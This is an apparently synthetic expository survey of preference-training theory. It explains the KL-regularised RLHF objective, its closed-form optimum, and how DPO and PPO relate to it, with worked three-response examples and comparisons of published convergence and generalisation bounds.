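# Exact-optimum assumptions and the actual training dynamics of PPO and DPO

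## The optimum that theory assumes and the training that is run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model according to people's judgements of its answers. A pretrained model only continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example answers first. People (or, often now, other models) then pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this preference stage as one of three in current "post-training", next to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

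Theory of the preference stage often deals with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which generates new answers as it trains and learns from their scores, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In proofs about either one, theorists usually derive the best possible model under the objective and assume that training returns exactly that model. Real runs take a limited number of noisy gradient steps on one network whose parameters are shared across all prompts, and engineers often stop them early. Researchers disagree about how much the assumption of an exact optimum leaves out.

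### Preferences, rewards and the penalty for drifting

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The model π is called a *policy*. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

To turn such pairs into mathematics, most authors use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It posits a hidden reward r(x,y) for each response and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference in reward:

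P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95%. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the win probabilities unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and defends the model mainly because it yields a simple loss.

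Classical RLHF fits a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn high reward from it. Left unchecked, this would push the policy towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model from before preference training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

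KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. The resulting *KL-regularised objective* is

J(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ],

an average over prompts of expected reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β lets it chase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the policy generates.

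### The KL-optimal policy

This objective has an exact solution that takes only a few lines to find. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. It would be a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

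π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Replacing the denominator by Z·π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique maximiser and the maximum value is β log Z. Lambert uses essentially this derivation in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his book, while Zhao derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

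Subtracting J(π) from the maximum, and averaging over prompts again, yields an identity that Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove as a lemma:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the *optimality gap*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the optimum. The identity holds for any policy, trained or not, so it gives a single number for how far training got.

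A small case shows the sizes involved. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 0, and let β = 1. Then Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.859, and dividing through gives π* = (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). The optimal value is log 1.859 = 0.620. The untrained model has an expected reward of 0.5 and pays no penalty, so its gap is 0.120. Here are four policies for the same prompt:

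| Policy | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Partly trained | 0.600, 0.240, 0.160 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.580 | 0.040 |
| KL-optimal | 0.731, 0.161, 0.108 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The policy that always answers A earns the most reward but has the worst gap, because the penalty subtracts more than the extra reward adds. More reward therefore does not always mean a policy is closer to the optimum. The partly trained policy has moved A's probability less than half of the way from 0.5 to 0.731, yet it has closed two thirds of the gap. This is typical near a smooth maximum. Han and colleagues prove more generally that, under their smoothness assumptions, the gap behaves like the square of the distance between the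 policy's parameters and the optimal ones. Individual probabilities can therefore still differ noticeably from their optimal values when the gap is small.

Every response has the same reward after the penalty at π*. This value is 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.620 for A and 0 − log(0.161/0.3) = 0.620 for B, so moving probability from one response to another can't raise the objective.

Nobody computes π* this way for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), there are about 10^470 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Zhao therefore treats the theorem as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. PPO and DPO are two ways of approaching π* without computing Z.

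### How DPO uses the optimum

DPO runs the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The derivation assumes the optimum at this step. The log-ratio on the right recovers the reward r only if π* is the exact maximiser for r. For a policy that has not yet reached that optimum, the same log-ratio corresponds to a different reward.

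Next, substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for both responses. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and the sum over 10^470 responses disappears with it:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Finally, put the network π_θ, with its adjustable parameters θ, in the place of π*, and choose θ to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. Write m_θ for the *margin*, meaning the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with each measured relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss is then

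L(θ) = −E[ log σ(β m_θ) ],

averaged over the preference pairs. Developers need neither a separate reward model nor freshly generated responses to minimise it.

In the three-response example, the margin between A and B at π* is log(0.731/0.5) − log(0.161/0.3), which is 1, the difference in their rewards. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer A to B 73% of the time, the average loss on that comparison has a minimum of 0.582, reached when the margin is 1, and cannot fall to zero because the judges are inconsistent.

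Rafailov and colleagues write that the RLHF objective can be "optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective". Throughout DPO training, any π_θ that gives every response some probability is the KL-optimal policy for *some* reward, namely β log(π_θ/π_ref), which they call the implicit reward. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function consistent with the preference model can be written in this form, up to a harmless constant for each prompt. Neither result establishes that gradient descent ends with an implicit reward that matches the true one. That requires the run to minimise the loss, the comparisons to determine the reward, and the network to be able to represent π*.

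The gradient of log π_θ(y|x) with respect to the parameters is the response's *score*. A single DPO step moves the parameters along the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, with a weight of β σ(−β m_θ). The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward misranks and shrinks as the margin m_θ grows. Because the step targets the difference between the two log-probabilities, it does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely.

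The exact-optimizer assumption also appears in teaching. Lambert contrasts online reinforcement learning, which moves in increments on new samples, with DPO, which he describes as going "directly to the optimal solution implied by the dataset". That phrase describes the minimiser of the loss, but an actual DPO run also moves in increments.

### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, before RLHF was used for language models. When PPO is applied to a language model, one iteration runs as follows.

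1. **Sample.** The current policy, held fixed for the moment as π_old, generates responses to a batch of prompts. The data are therefore *on-policy*: they come from the model under training.
2. **Score.** The reward model grades each complete response, and the program subtracts β(log π − log π_ref), the response's share of the KL penalty.
3. **Estimate advantages.** A second learned function, the value function V, predicts from the text so far how much penalised reward is still to come. At each token t the program computes the surprise δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where s_t is the text up to that point and r_t the reward received there. The advantage is a discounted sum of present and later surprises, Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + …, with constants γ and λ that control how far ahead it looks. A positive advantage marks a token after which things went better than V had predicted.
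4. **Take clipped updates.** Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the changing policy divided by its probability under π_old. The program takes several passes over the batch, in small portions, and climbs the average of min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t). It also fits V to the rewards that actually came in. Then it discards the batch, and the new policy becomes π_old.

The clip removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability above 1+ε times its value at the start of the iteration, or to cut a bad token's below 1−ε times that value. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a computationally light approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move per update, which earlier methods enforced with computationally heavy second-order calculations. In the original experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared versions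 of the method across seven robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the version with neither clip nor penalty scored −0.39. Their policy networks had two layers of 64 units, so the size of the effect may be different in language models.

PPO restrains the policy in two ways. The clip limits movement from π_old, which changes at every iteration, and the β penalty limits movement from π_ref, which stays fixed. Of these two reference points, only π_ref appears in the definition of π*.

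In the three-response example, with each response treated as a single token, the penalty starts at zero, the average reward is 0.5, and the exact advantages are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B and C. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to move the probabilities beyond 0.6 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.16 for C, which is the partly trained policy in the table. If no update oversteps the clip, reaching π* takes at least three iterations, even with exact advantages. In practice, advantages are estimated from samples, and a batch of four responses contains no A one time in sixteen.

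*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clipped updates as an inner optimisation loop within each iteration. PPO therefore involves two optimisations, one of the clipped objective for the current batch and one of J over the whole run. Schulman and colleagues claim only that each iteration "(approximately)" maximises the clipped objective, and PPO includes no check that the optimisation of J is complete.

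### DPO and online reinforcement learning in 2026

The gap between the assumed optimum and actual training is relevant to current systems because PPO and DPO both remain in use. Lambert lists several models from the second half of 2025 whose developers relied on DPO or a close variant. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 went through DPO after supervised fine-tuning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised version before a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and NVIDIA combined DPO with another offline loss for Nemotron 3. Lambert hypothesises that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering capacity for methods with a higher ceiling. Online reinforcement learning has meanwhile spread well beyond human preferences, and PPO is now one of several policy-gradient algorithms that Lambert's textbook covers.

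### Three ways to miss the optimum

A trained policy can fall short of π* because the comparisons were too few or badly chosen, because the network cannot represent π*, or because optimisation stopped before it was complete. These correspond to the generalisation, approximation and optimisation questions that Zhao takes as the classical division of deep learning theory. For DPO they can be written as a sum. Let π_best be the policy with the highest J that the network can represent, π_n the exact minimiser of the loss on n comparisons, and π_T the policy that training returns after T steps:

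J(π*) − J(π_T) = [J(π*) − J(π_best)] + [J(π_best) − J(π_n)] + [J(π_n) − J(π_T)].

The brackets measure, in order, the limits of the network, the limits of the data and the incompleteness of the optimisation. Only the third can be negative, because a run that stops before it fits the noise in its sample may do better on J than the exact minimiser would. Incomplete optimisation therefore departs from the theory but does not always make the result worse.

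More labels do not always remove the data error. Suppose judges compare A with B a million times and never see C. The comparisons determine the ratio of A's probability to B's, but a policy that answers C nine times in ten and splits the rest between A and B in the correct ratio fits them as well as π* does. With PPO, the data error enters through the reward model, however well the policy then optimises it.

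Han and colleagues assume that the network can represent π*, and they define the DPO policy as the exact minimiser of the loss. With those two errors removed, they prove a bound on the gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with a factor that depends on which pairs the judges compared. The bound does not depend on the number of training steps. They also assume that the loss has a single minimiser in the limit of unlimited data, and they remark that otherwise optimisation and initialisation could determine which minimiser the estimate approaches. These simplifications are reasonable for their purpose, which is choosing which pairs to label, but the theorem cannot count as evidence about the optimisation error because it assumes that error is zero.

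In an experiment the errors are hard to tell apart. The policy (0.6, 0.24, 0.16) can result from one clipped PPO iteration with a perfect reward model, from exact optimisation against a faulty reward model that puts A ahead by 0.405 instead of 1, or from exact optimisation of the true reward with β set to 2.47. Someone who saw only the final probabilities could not tell whether to train for longer, collect more labels or lower β.

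The literature contains three competing views of the exact-optimum assumption. The first is that it is a sound simplification, because convergence guarantees show that suitable training comes close enough to the optimum for the theory's conclusions to hold. The second is that the objective is flawed, so even a perfect optimiser would return the wrong policy. The third is that the path of gradient steps through a shared network determines what the model learns. Proponents of this third view cite PPO runs that collapse and chosen responses that lose probability under DPO.

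## The case for assuming the exact optimum

On the first view, theorists can assume an exact optimum without believing that any training run reaches one. A set of preference comparisons holds limited information about what people want, and even a perfect optimiser cannot extract more. To measure the error this limit causes, theorists set every other error to zero, including the optimiser's. A separate theorem can then bound how far a real run falls short of the optimum, and the total error is the sum of the two. Statisticians likewise study maximum-likelihood estimates without asking which numerical routine computes them.

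The errors add under quite general conditions. There are also proofs that the optimisation error becomes small, but only for models much simpler than a language model.

### Oracles in the proofs

In theoretical work, an oracle is an imaginary device that solves a problem exactly and without any computation. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) define a "policy improvement oracle" that takes any reward function and returns its KL-optimal policy. This lets them set computational difficulties aside. They later propose PPO and DPO as practical approximations to the oracle, but warn that PPO is unstable and sensitive to implementation details.

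The oracle enters their proofs through an identity. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward model's estimate of it, and π̂ the policy that the oracle returns for r̂. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β KL(π*‖π̂).

E_π* and E_π̂ are averages over the responses of the ideal policy and the returned policy, respectively. The gap therefore depends on how much r̂ underrates the ideal policy's responses and overrates the returned policy's. Exact optimisation contributes only the KL term, which cannot increase the gap.

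Now suppose that a real run returns π_T, which falls short of π̂ by an amount ε on the objective with the learned reward. The algebra behind the identity works for any policy, so it gives

J(π*) − J(π_T) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π_T[r̂ − r] − β KL(π*‖π̂) + ε.

The optimisation error appears as one added number, as the first view requires. But the overrating is now averaged over π_T's responses, so the point where training stops also changes how much the reward model's mistakes contribute.

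In the three-response example, the faulty reward model puts A ahead by 0.405 instead of 1. With exact optimisation, the terms are 0.435 − 0.357 − 0.038, and the gap on the true reward is 0.040. If the policy never moves from its starting point, the optimisation error ε on the learned reward is only 0.020, but the overrating term rises from −0.357 to −0.297. The gap on the true reward then becomes 0.120, an increase of 0.080.

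Xiong and colleagues use a *pessimistic* reward model, which remedies the overrating term, although they designed it for a different purpose. The model lowers its estimates wherever comparisons are scarce, so that with high probability r̂ never exceeds r. The overrating term then cannot be positive for any policy, and the gap is at most E_π*[r − r̂] + ε. Theorists who use such a model can therefore deal with optimisation afterwards.

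Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make a stronger assumption, that an oracle can exactly fit the reward model, maximise the KL-regularised objective, and minimise the DPO loss. Neither RLHF nor DPO can then lose the comparison because of a badly tuned optimiser.

The assumption can also help locate the cause of a failure. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explicitly assume that policy gradient converges to the closed-form optimum. They consider three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. The third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27, and minimising the reward loss exactly then gives it an infinitely higher reward than the first. A policy trained on that reward converges to the third response,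 whose true reward is 0. Since the optimisation is perfect by assumption, the fault must lie in how the loss treats pairs with few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose softening the labels as training proceeds.

The same example shows a drawback of the assumption. No run reaches an infinite reward difference, and a run that stops after a few steps would have a much smaller error than the exact minimiser. Nika and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the size of the parameters.

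### What n comparisons can teach

Nika and colleagues describe each prompt and response by fixed lists of numbers, called features. In their setting the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy is *log-linear*: the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum of d_P features, minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. They assume that some choice of weights reproduces the true reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and that another reproduces π*. With the network's error and the optimiser's error both at zero, only the data error remains. After n comparisons the optimality gap is of the order of

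- √(d_R/n) for RLHF, and
- d_P/(βn) for DPO,

where β is the penalty coefficient. These expressions omit constants, logarithms and a coverage factor, which is large when the compared responses hardly differ in some of the features. Nika and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a cleverer proof could not improve the order.

Suppose that d_R and d_P are both 100 and β is 0.1. With 60,000 comparisons, the expressions come to 0.041 for RLHF and 0.017 for DPO. With 600, they come to 0.41 and 1.67, and the DPO figure exceeds the whole range of the reward. The two are equal at 10,000 comparisons, so if the hidden constants are similar, RLHF has the advantage with fewer comparisons than that and DPO with more.

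Lowering β hurts DPO in this formula, but it also lowers the bound on a loss that the optimality gap leaves out. Nika and colleagues mainly measure the shortfall in reward alone, against the policy π_opt that earns the most reward with no penalty. On that measure, both methods lose up to a further β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref). The best compromise for DPO is a β of order √(d_P/n), which makes the data error of the same order. After this tuning, the methods differ in the number of features each has to learn, so RLHF needs fewer comparisons if the reward is much simpler than the policy that earns it.

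Xiong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own oracle. In their theorems, the number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward model, not the generator, and they point out that even small models can judge sentiment accurately. The best argument for the oracle is that such a result would be much harder to find if the proof also had to track learning rates and batch sizes.

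The bounds are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting the error of a particular language model. If every parameter of a seven-billion-parameter policy counts as a feature, the DPO expression with 60,000 comparisons exceeds one million, while the largest possible loss of reward is 1.

### Adding the optimisation error

Nika and colleagues then remove the oracle. For DPO they analyse plain gradient descent, in which every step uses all n comparisons. After t steps their bound on the optimality gap is

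d_P/(βn) + (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t,

up to constants. The new term is the optimisation error, and it shrinks by the factor 1 − β/n at each step. For RLHF the bound is

√(d_R/n) + (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β,

where (1 − 1/n)^t comes from fitting the reward model and e^(−t)/β from training the policy. Every added term decays exponentially in t, and Nika and colleagues infer that their conclusions from the exact case still hold. This is the pattern that the first view predicts: the exact analysis survives intact, with a vanishing correction.

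The correction vanishes very slowly for DPO. With β = 0.1, n = 60,000 and t = 1,000, which is roughly the number of steps in one pass through the data with batches of 64, the factor (1 − β/n)^t is 0.998. The bound's optimisation term therefore falls only from 10 to 9.98. Halving it takes about 416,000 steps, and bringing it down to the data error of 0.017 takes nearly four million. Each step in the theorem uses the whole dataset, so this is nearly four million passes through the data, compared with about one in a real run of 1,000 steps.

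The expression is an upper bound with hidden constants and has to cover the worst case, so it does not show that DPO is slow in practice. If only one of the n comparisons carries information about some feature, that comparison makes up 1/n of the average loss. The gradient for that feature is then tiny, and learning it takes on the order of n steps. The model can learn features that thousands of comparisons share far sooner. The theorem is compatible with both fast and slow training at t = 1,000, so it cannot justify the exact-optimizer assumption for a run of that length.

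By contrast, the policy term for RLHF falls below 0.001 within ten steps. This result is for a version of natural policy gradient, not PPO. The algorithm rescales the gradient by a matrix built from the features of every possible response to every prompt in the data. The proof requires the feature vectors of these prompt-response pairs to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as pairs. Nika and colleagues do not consider this restrictive, because one can always construct other features. But language models have so many possible responses that this construction is impossible in practice.

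### Faster convergence with better sampling

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, object that earlier theory relies on impractical assumptions, such as an oracle for maximum-likelihood estimation, and they study the gradient steps themselves. Online DPO draws new pairs of responses during training and obtains preferences for them. Their policy is *tabular*, meaning each response has its own parameter. Let δ(y,y′) be the difference in true reward between responses y and y′ minus their difference in implicit reward. At the optimal policy π*, δ is zero for every pair. Shi and colleagues prove that the optimality gap is at most the average of δ when y is drawn from π* and y′ from the current policy, so a bound on δ also bounds the gap.

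When the pairs come uniformly from all responses and the gradient is exact, |δ| is at most 0.588^t after t steps. This is *linear* convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. For three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, uniform sampling provably cannot do better than this near the optimum. With the mixed sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^t − 1) and convergence is *quadratic*, meaning that the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the mixed sampler.

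The difference comes from the shape of the sigmoid σ. The DPO gradient depends on the error in the predicted win probability, and an error δ in a reward difference z changes that probability by about σ′(z)·δ. The slope σ′(z) is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards and 0.197 when their rewards differ by one point. Uniform sampling therefore corrects close pairs faster than pairs with a larger reward difference, and no single learning rate suits both.

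The solution is to sample each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(z), which equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z). Uniformly sampled pairs account for the constant 2. For the exponentials, the program draws one response with more weight on high rewards and the other with more weight on low rewards. With a suitable learning rate, one step then cancels all first-order error and leaves only terms of order δ². The true rewards are unknown, so the practical version uses the current policy's implicit rewards. With the true rewards, the bound would improve to 0.5^(2^t − 1).

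Gradient noise removes most of this speed. When the noise scale s is below 1/576, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers reach an error of about 14s in roughly log(1/s) steps, though the practical version needs an extra step that rejects some extreme pairs. They have no such guarantee for uniform sampling with noise and leave its behaviour as an open problem.

They also tested an adapted sampler on language models. After three rounds of training on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the model trained with it beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for DPO with both responses from the current policy and 73.3% for DPO with both from the reference policy. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and they ran no tests on public benchmarks. The experiment supports the choice of sampler, but three rounds on a neural network provide little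 evidence about convergence rates. It also gives some support to the first view, because Xiong and colleagues had used their oracle to argue that fresh responses improve on a fixed dataset, and that conclusion held here in training that was far from exact.

### Generalisation theory in 2026

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work misses what reinforcement learning itself contributes because it assumes an oracle that maximises the policy objective exactly. They study a policy trained on n prompts with access to the true rewards, and split its gap into a concentration error, an optimisation error and a generalisation error. The analysis again assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, and also that the part of the feature space that training does not cover shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

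The exact optimum on the n prompts has a gap of order n^(−1/2). Gradient ascent adds an error of order t^(−1/4), and stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step, adds t^(−1/8). To match the exact optimum, gradient ascent needs about n² steps and the stochastic version about n⁴. With 1,000 prompts, that is about a million and a trillion steps, respectively. The theorems apply to the step with the smallest full gradient, whereas developers normally keep the last step or choose one by its test scores. Li and colleagues confirmed the trends in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions. Despite their criticism, their result is a sum that includes the exact optimum's error as one term, which is the form required for the first view.

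Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do without the optimum. They take any trained policy, measure its objective on n prompts with K responses each, and bound the difference between that measurement and the true objective. The bound has three parts:

- a sampling error from the finite number of prompts and responses;
- a reward error, equal to the reward model's typical error on its training data times a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those data;
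- a clipping error, which arises because programs often cap the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) at some threshold τ to limit noise.

With β = 0.1, τ = 10, 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, the sampling error is at most 0.21 with 95% confidence. The theory also covers the common practice of saving many versions of a model during training and keeping the best. Choosing among 100 versions raises the bound to 0.31. Both bounds hold even if the run has not converged.

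In exchange, Tang and colleagues give up any comparison with π*. Their bound can show that a policy's measured score is trustworthy, but a policy that had learned nothing could satisfy it too. When they specialise the result to stochastic gradient descent, they bring back part of the assumption by modelling the late steps as random motion around a locally stable optimum.

### What a language model lacks

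The available guarantees on optimisation error depend on the following conditions. The table omits constants, and its rows for Shi and colleagues show bounds on the error in reward differences.

| Analysis | Policy | Update | Optimisation error after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues, DPO | Log-linear | Gradient over all comparisons | (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t |
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF policy | Log-linear | Exact natural gradient | e^(−t)/β |
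| Shi and colleagues, uniform | Tabular | Exact gradient | 0.588^t |
| Shi and colleagues, mixed | Tabular | Exact gradient | 0.611^(2^t − 1) |
| Li and colleagues, full gradient | Log-linear | Gradient over all prompts | t^(−1/4) |
| Li and colleagues, stochastic | Log-linear | Gradient for one prompt | t^(−1/8) |

A language model's responses all share the same parameters, and its internal features change as it trains, so it is neither tabular nor log-linear. With a log-linear policy, the DPO loss is a form of logistic regression, which is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Nika and colleagues warn that the smoothness their proof needs may not hold for other policies. In a tabular model, an update to one response affects the others only through normalisation. If each prompt also has a single comparison, DPO can only make the chosen response more likely.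 Shi and colleagues name the tabular setting as a limitation of their work.

Developers training language models also lack exact gradients, so they estimate them from small batches and a few sampled responses. Even Li and colleagues' stochastic method averages over every possible response to its one prompt.

A fixed dataset also lacks coverage. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that DPO would need infinite data covering all prompts and responses to converge to π*. They also calculate that the reference policy rarely produces the responses π* favours. If typical responses score one point below the best possible reward and β is 0.1, filtering responses drawn from π_ref so that those kept follow π* would keep only about 0.004% of them. Splitting the filtering into eleven stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy, raises the rate above 36% per stage.

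Coverage is the easiest of the missing conditions to restore. Xiong and colleagues prove that online training with deliberate exploration doesn't need a good initial dataset, but the proof uses the oracle in every round and relies on uncertainty estimates that nobody can yet compute reliably for neural networks. The other two conditions have no comparable remedy, so evidence that a language model's optimisation error is small must come from measuring the training run.

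## The view that the objective itself is at fault

On the second view, the policy that minimises the loss can be the wrong one, in which case a better optimiser does not help. Convergence guarantees do not address this problem, because they only bound how far a run ends from that minimiser. Critics who take this view mostly object to the DPO loss, not the KL-regularised objective J. J averages over every response a policy might give, while the DPO loss includes only the pairs that judges compared. The two have the same optimum only under certain conditions on the comparisons, the labels and the network.

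### Responses that nobody compared

In the three-response example, where the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β is 1, suppose the dataset contains only the label "A beats B". Two very different policies then have the same DPO loss:

| Policy | A, B, C | Margin | DPO loss | Objective J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-optimal | 0.731, 0.161, 0.108 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Mostly C | 0.045, 0.010, 0.945 | 1 | 0.313 | −1.280 | 1.900 |

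The policy that mostly answers C has a gap almost sixteen times the untrained model's 0.120. Both policies have the same ratio of A's probability to B's, 4.53, and the label constrains only that ratio. In J, the KL penalty for the policy that mostly answers C is 1.325, mainly because C's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.945. The DPO loss doesn't include this penalty, whereas PPO would soon sample C and subtract it.

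More comparisons remove the ambiguity if they reach C. Suppose judges also compare B with C, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C half the time. When the first response of a pair wins with probability p, the average loss on that pair is

−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm),

which has a single minimum where σ(βm) = p. At that point βm equals the true difference in reward. The margin between A and B must therefore be 1, and the margin between B and C must be 0. If c is B's log-probability relative to the reference, the three probabilities are 0.5e^(c+1), 0.3e^c and 0.2e^c. They sum to one only when e^c = 1/1.859, which gives π* and nothing else. The judges never had to compare A with C, because a chain of comparisons that links all the responses is enough.

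A preference dataset for a language model contains no such chain. It typically has one pair per prompt, so the loss constrains only one ratio for each prompt. The probabilities of the other responses depend on the network and how it is trained.

### Labels that never disagree

The minimiser in this calculation was finite only because the judges sometimes disagreed. If every label puts A above B, the loss is log(1 + e^(−βm)), which keeps falling as the margin m grows and never reaches a minimum. Azar and colleagues made this objection to DPO in 2024, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) builds on it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference that is certain corresponds to an infinite difference in reward, and no finite penalty can offset it. Changing β only rescales the margin needed to reach a given loss. For a loss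 of 0.01, the margin must be 4.6 if β is 1 and 46 if β is 0.1.

Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree, because many datasets have only one label per pair. If 73% of judges prefer A and developers ask one of them, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. On such data, there is no exact minimiser for training to return, which is a more basic problem for the exact-optimizer assumption than slow convergence. Nika and colleagues' cap on parameter size ensures that a minimiser exists, but its position then depends on the cap.

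The reward model's loss has the same flaw, as Zhu and colleagues' example showed. Fisch and colleagues argue that RLHF is still safer, because developers can regularise the reward model separately. Once its rewards are finite, the KL-optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). In the notation used here, it is

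L_IPO(θ) = E[(m_θ − 1/(2β))²].

IPO gives the margin a fixed target and penalises a policy for overshooting it as well as for falling short. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive the exact optimum. Let s(y) be the probability that response y beats a rival drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If that distribution covers every response, the unique minimiser of the average IPO loss is

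π_IPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β).

This is the formula for the KL-optimal policy with a win rate in place of the reward. Since a win rate lies between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1/β. In the three-response example with evenly sampled pairs, exact IPO gives (0.558, 0.265, 0.177). If the judges always preferred A to both alternatives, IPO would give (0.622, 0.227, 0.151), whereas DPO would push A's probability to 1.

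IPO therefore has a well-defined optimum, but of a different objective, which can favour one response even when another beats every rival. Suppose response D beats both E and F in 51% of comparisons, while E always beats F. With even sampling and a uniform reference, D's average win rate is 0.507 and E's is 0.663, so IPO favours E. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution prevents such reversals for all possible preferences. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, however, IPO always ranks the responses correctly relative to the reference.

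Fisch and colleagues also found that, under IPO, further evidence for a response can reduce its lead. If judges prefer a second response to a first and a third to the second, IPO separates the third from the first by twice the target margin. Adding the consistent label that the third also beats the first shrinks the separation to four thirds of that margin.

### Optima outside the data

Fisch and colleagues describe the full set of DPO optima in a simple case. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. For any β, every global minimiser then has an infinite margin on every pair. They also prove that a policy approaches the minimum loss exactly when two conditions hold:

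- its total probability on rejected responses goes to zero;
- every chosen response keeps some probability, however small.

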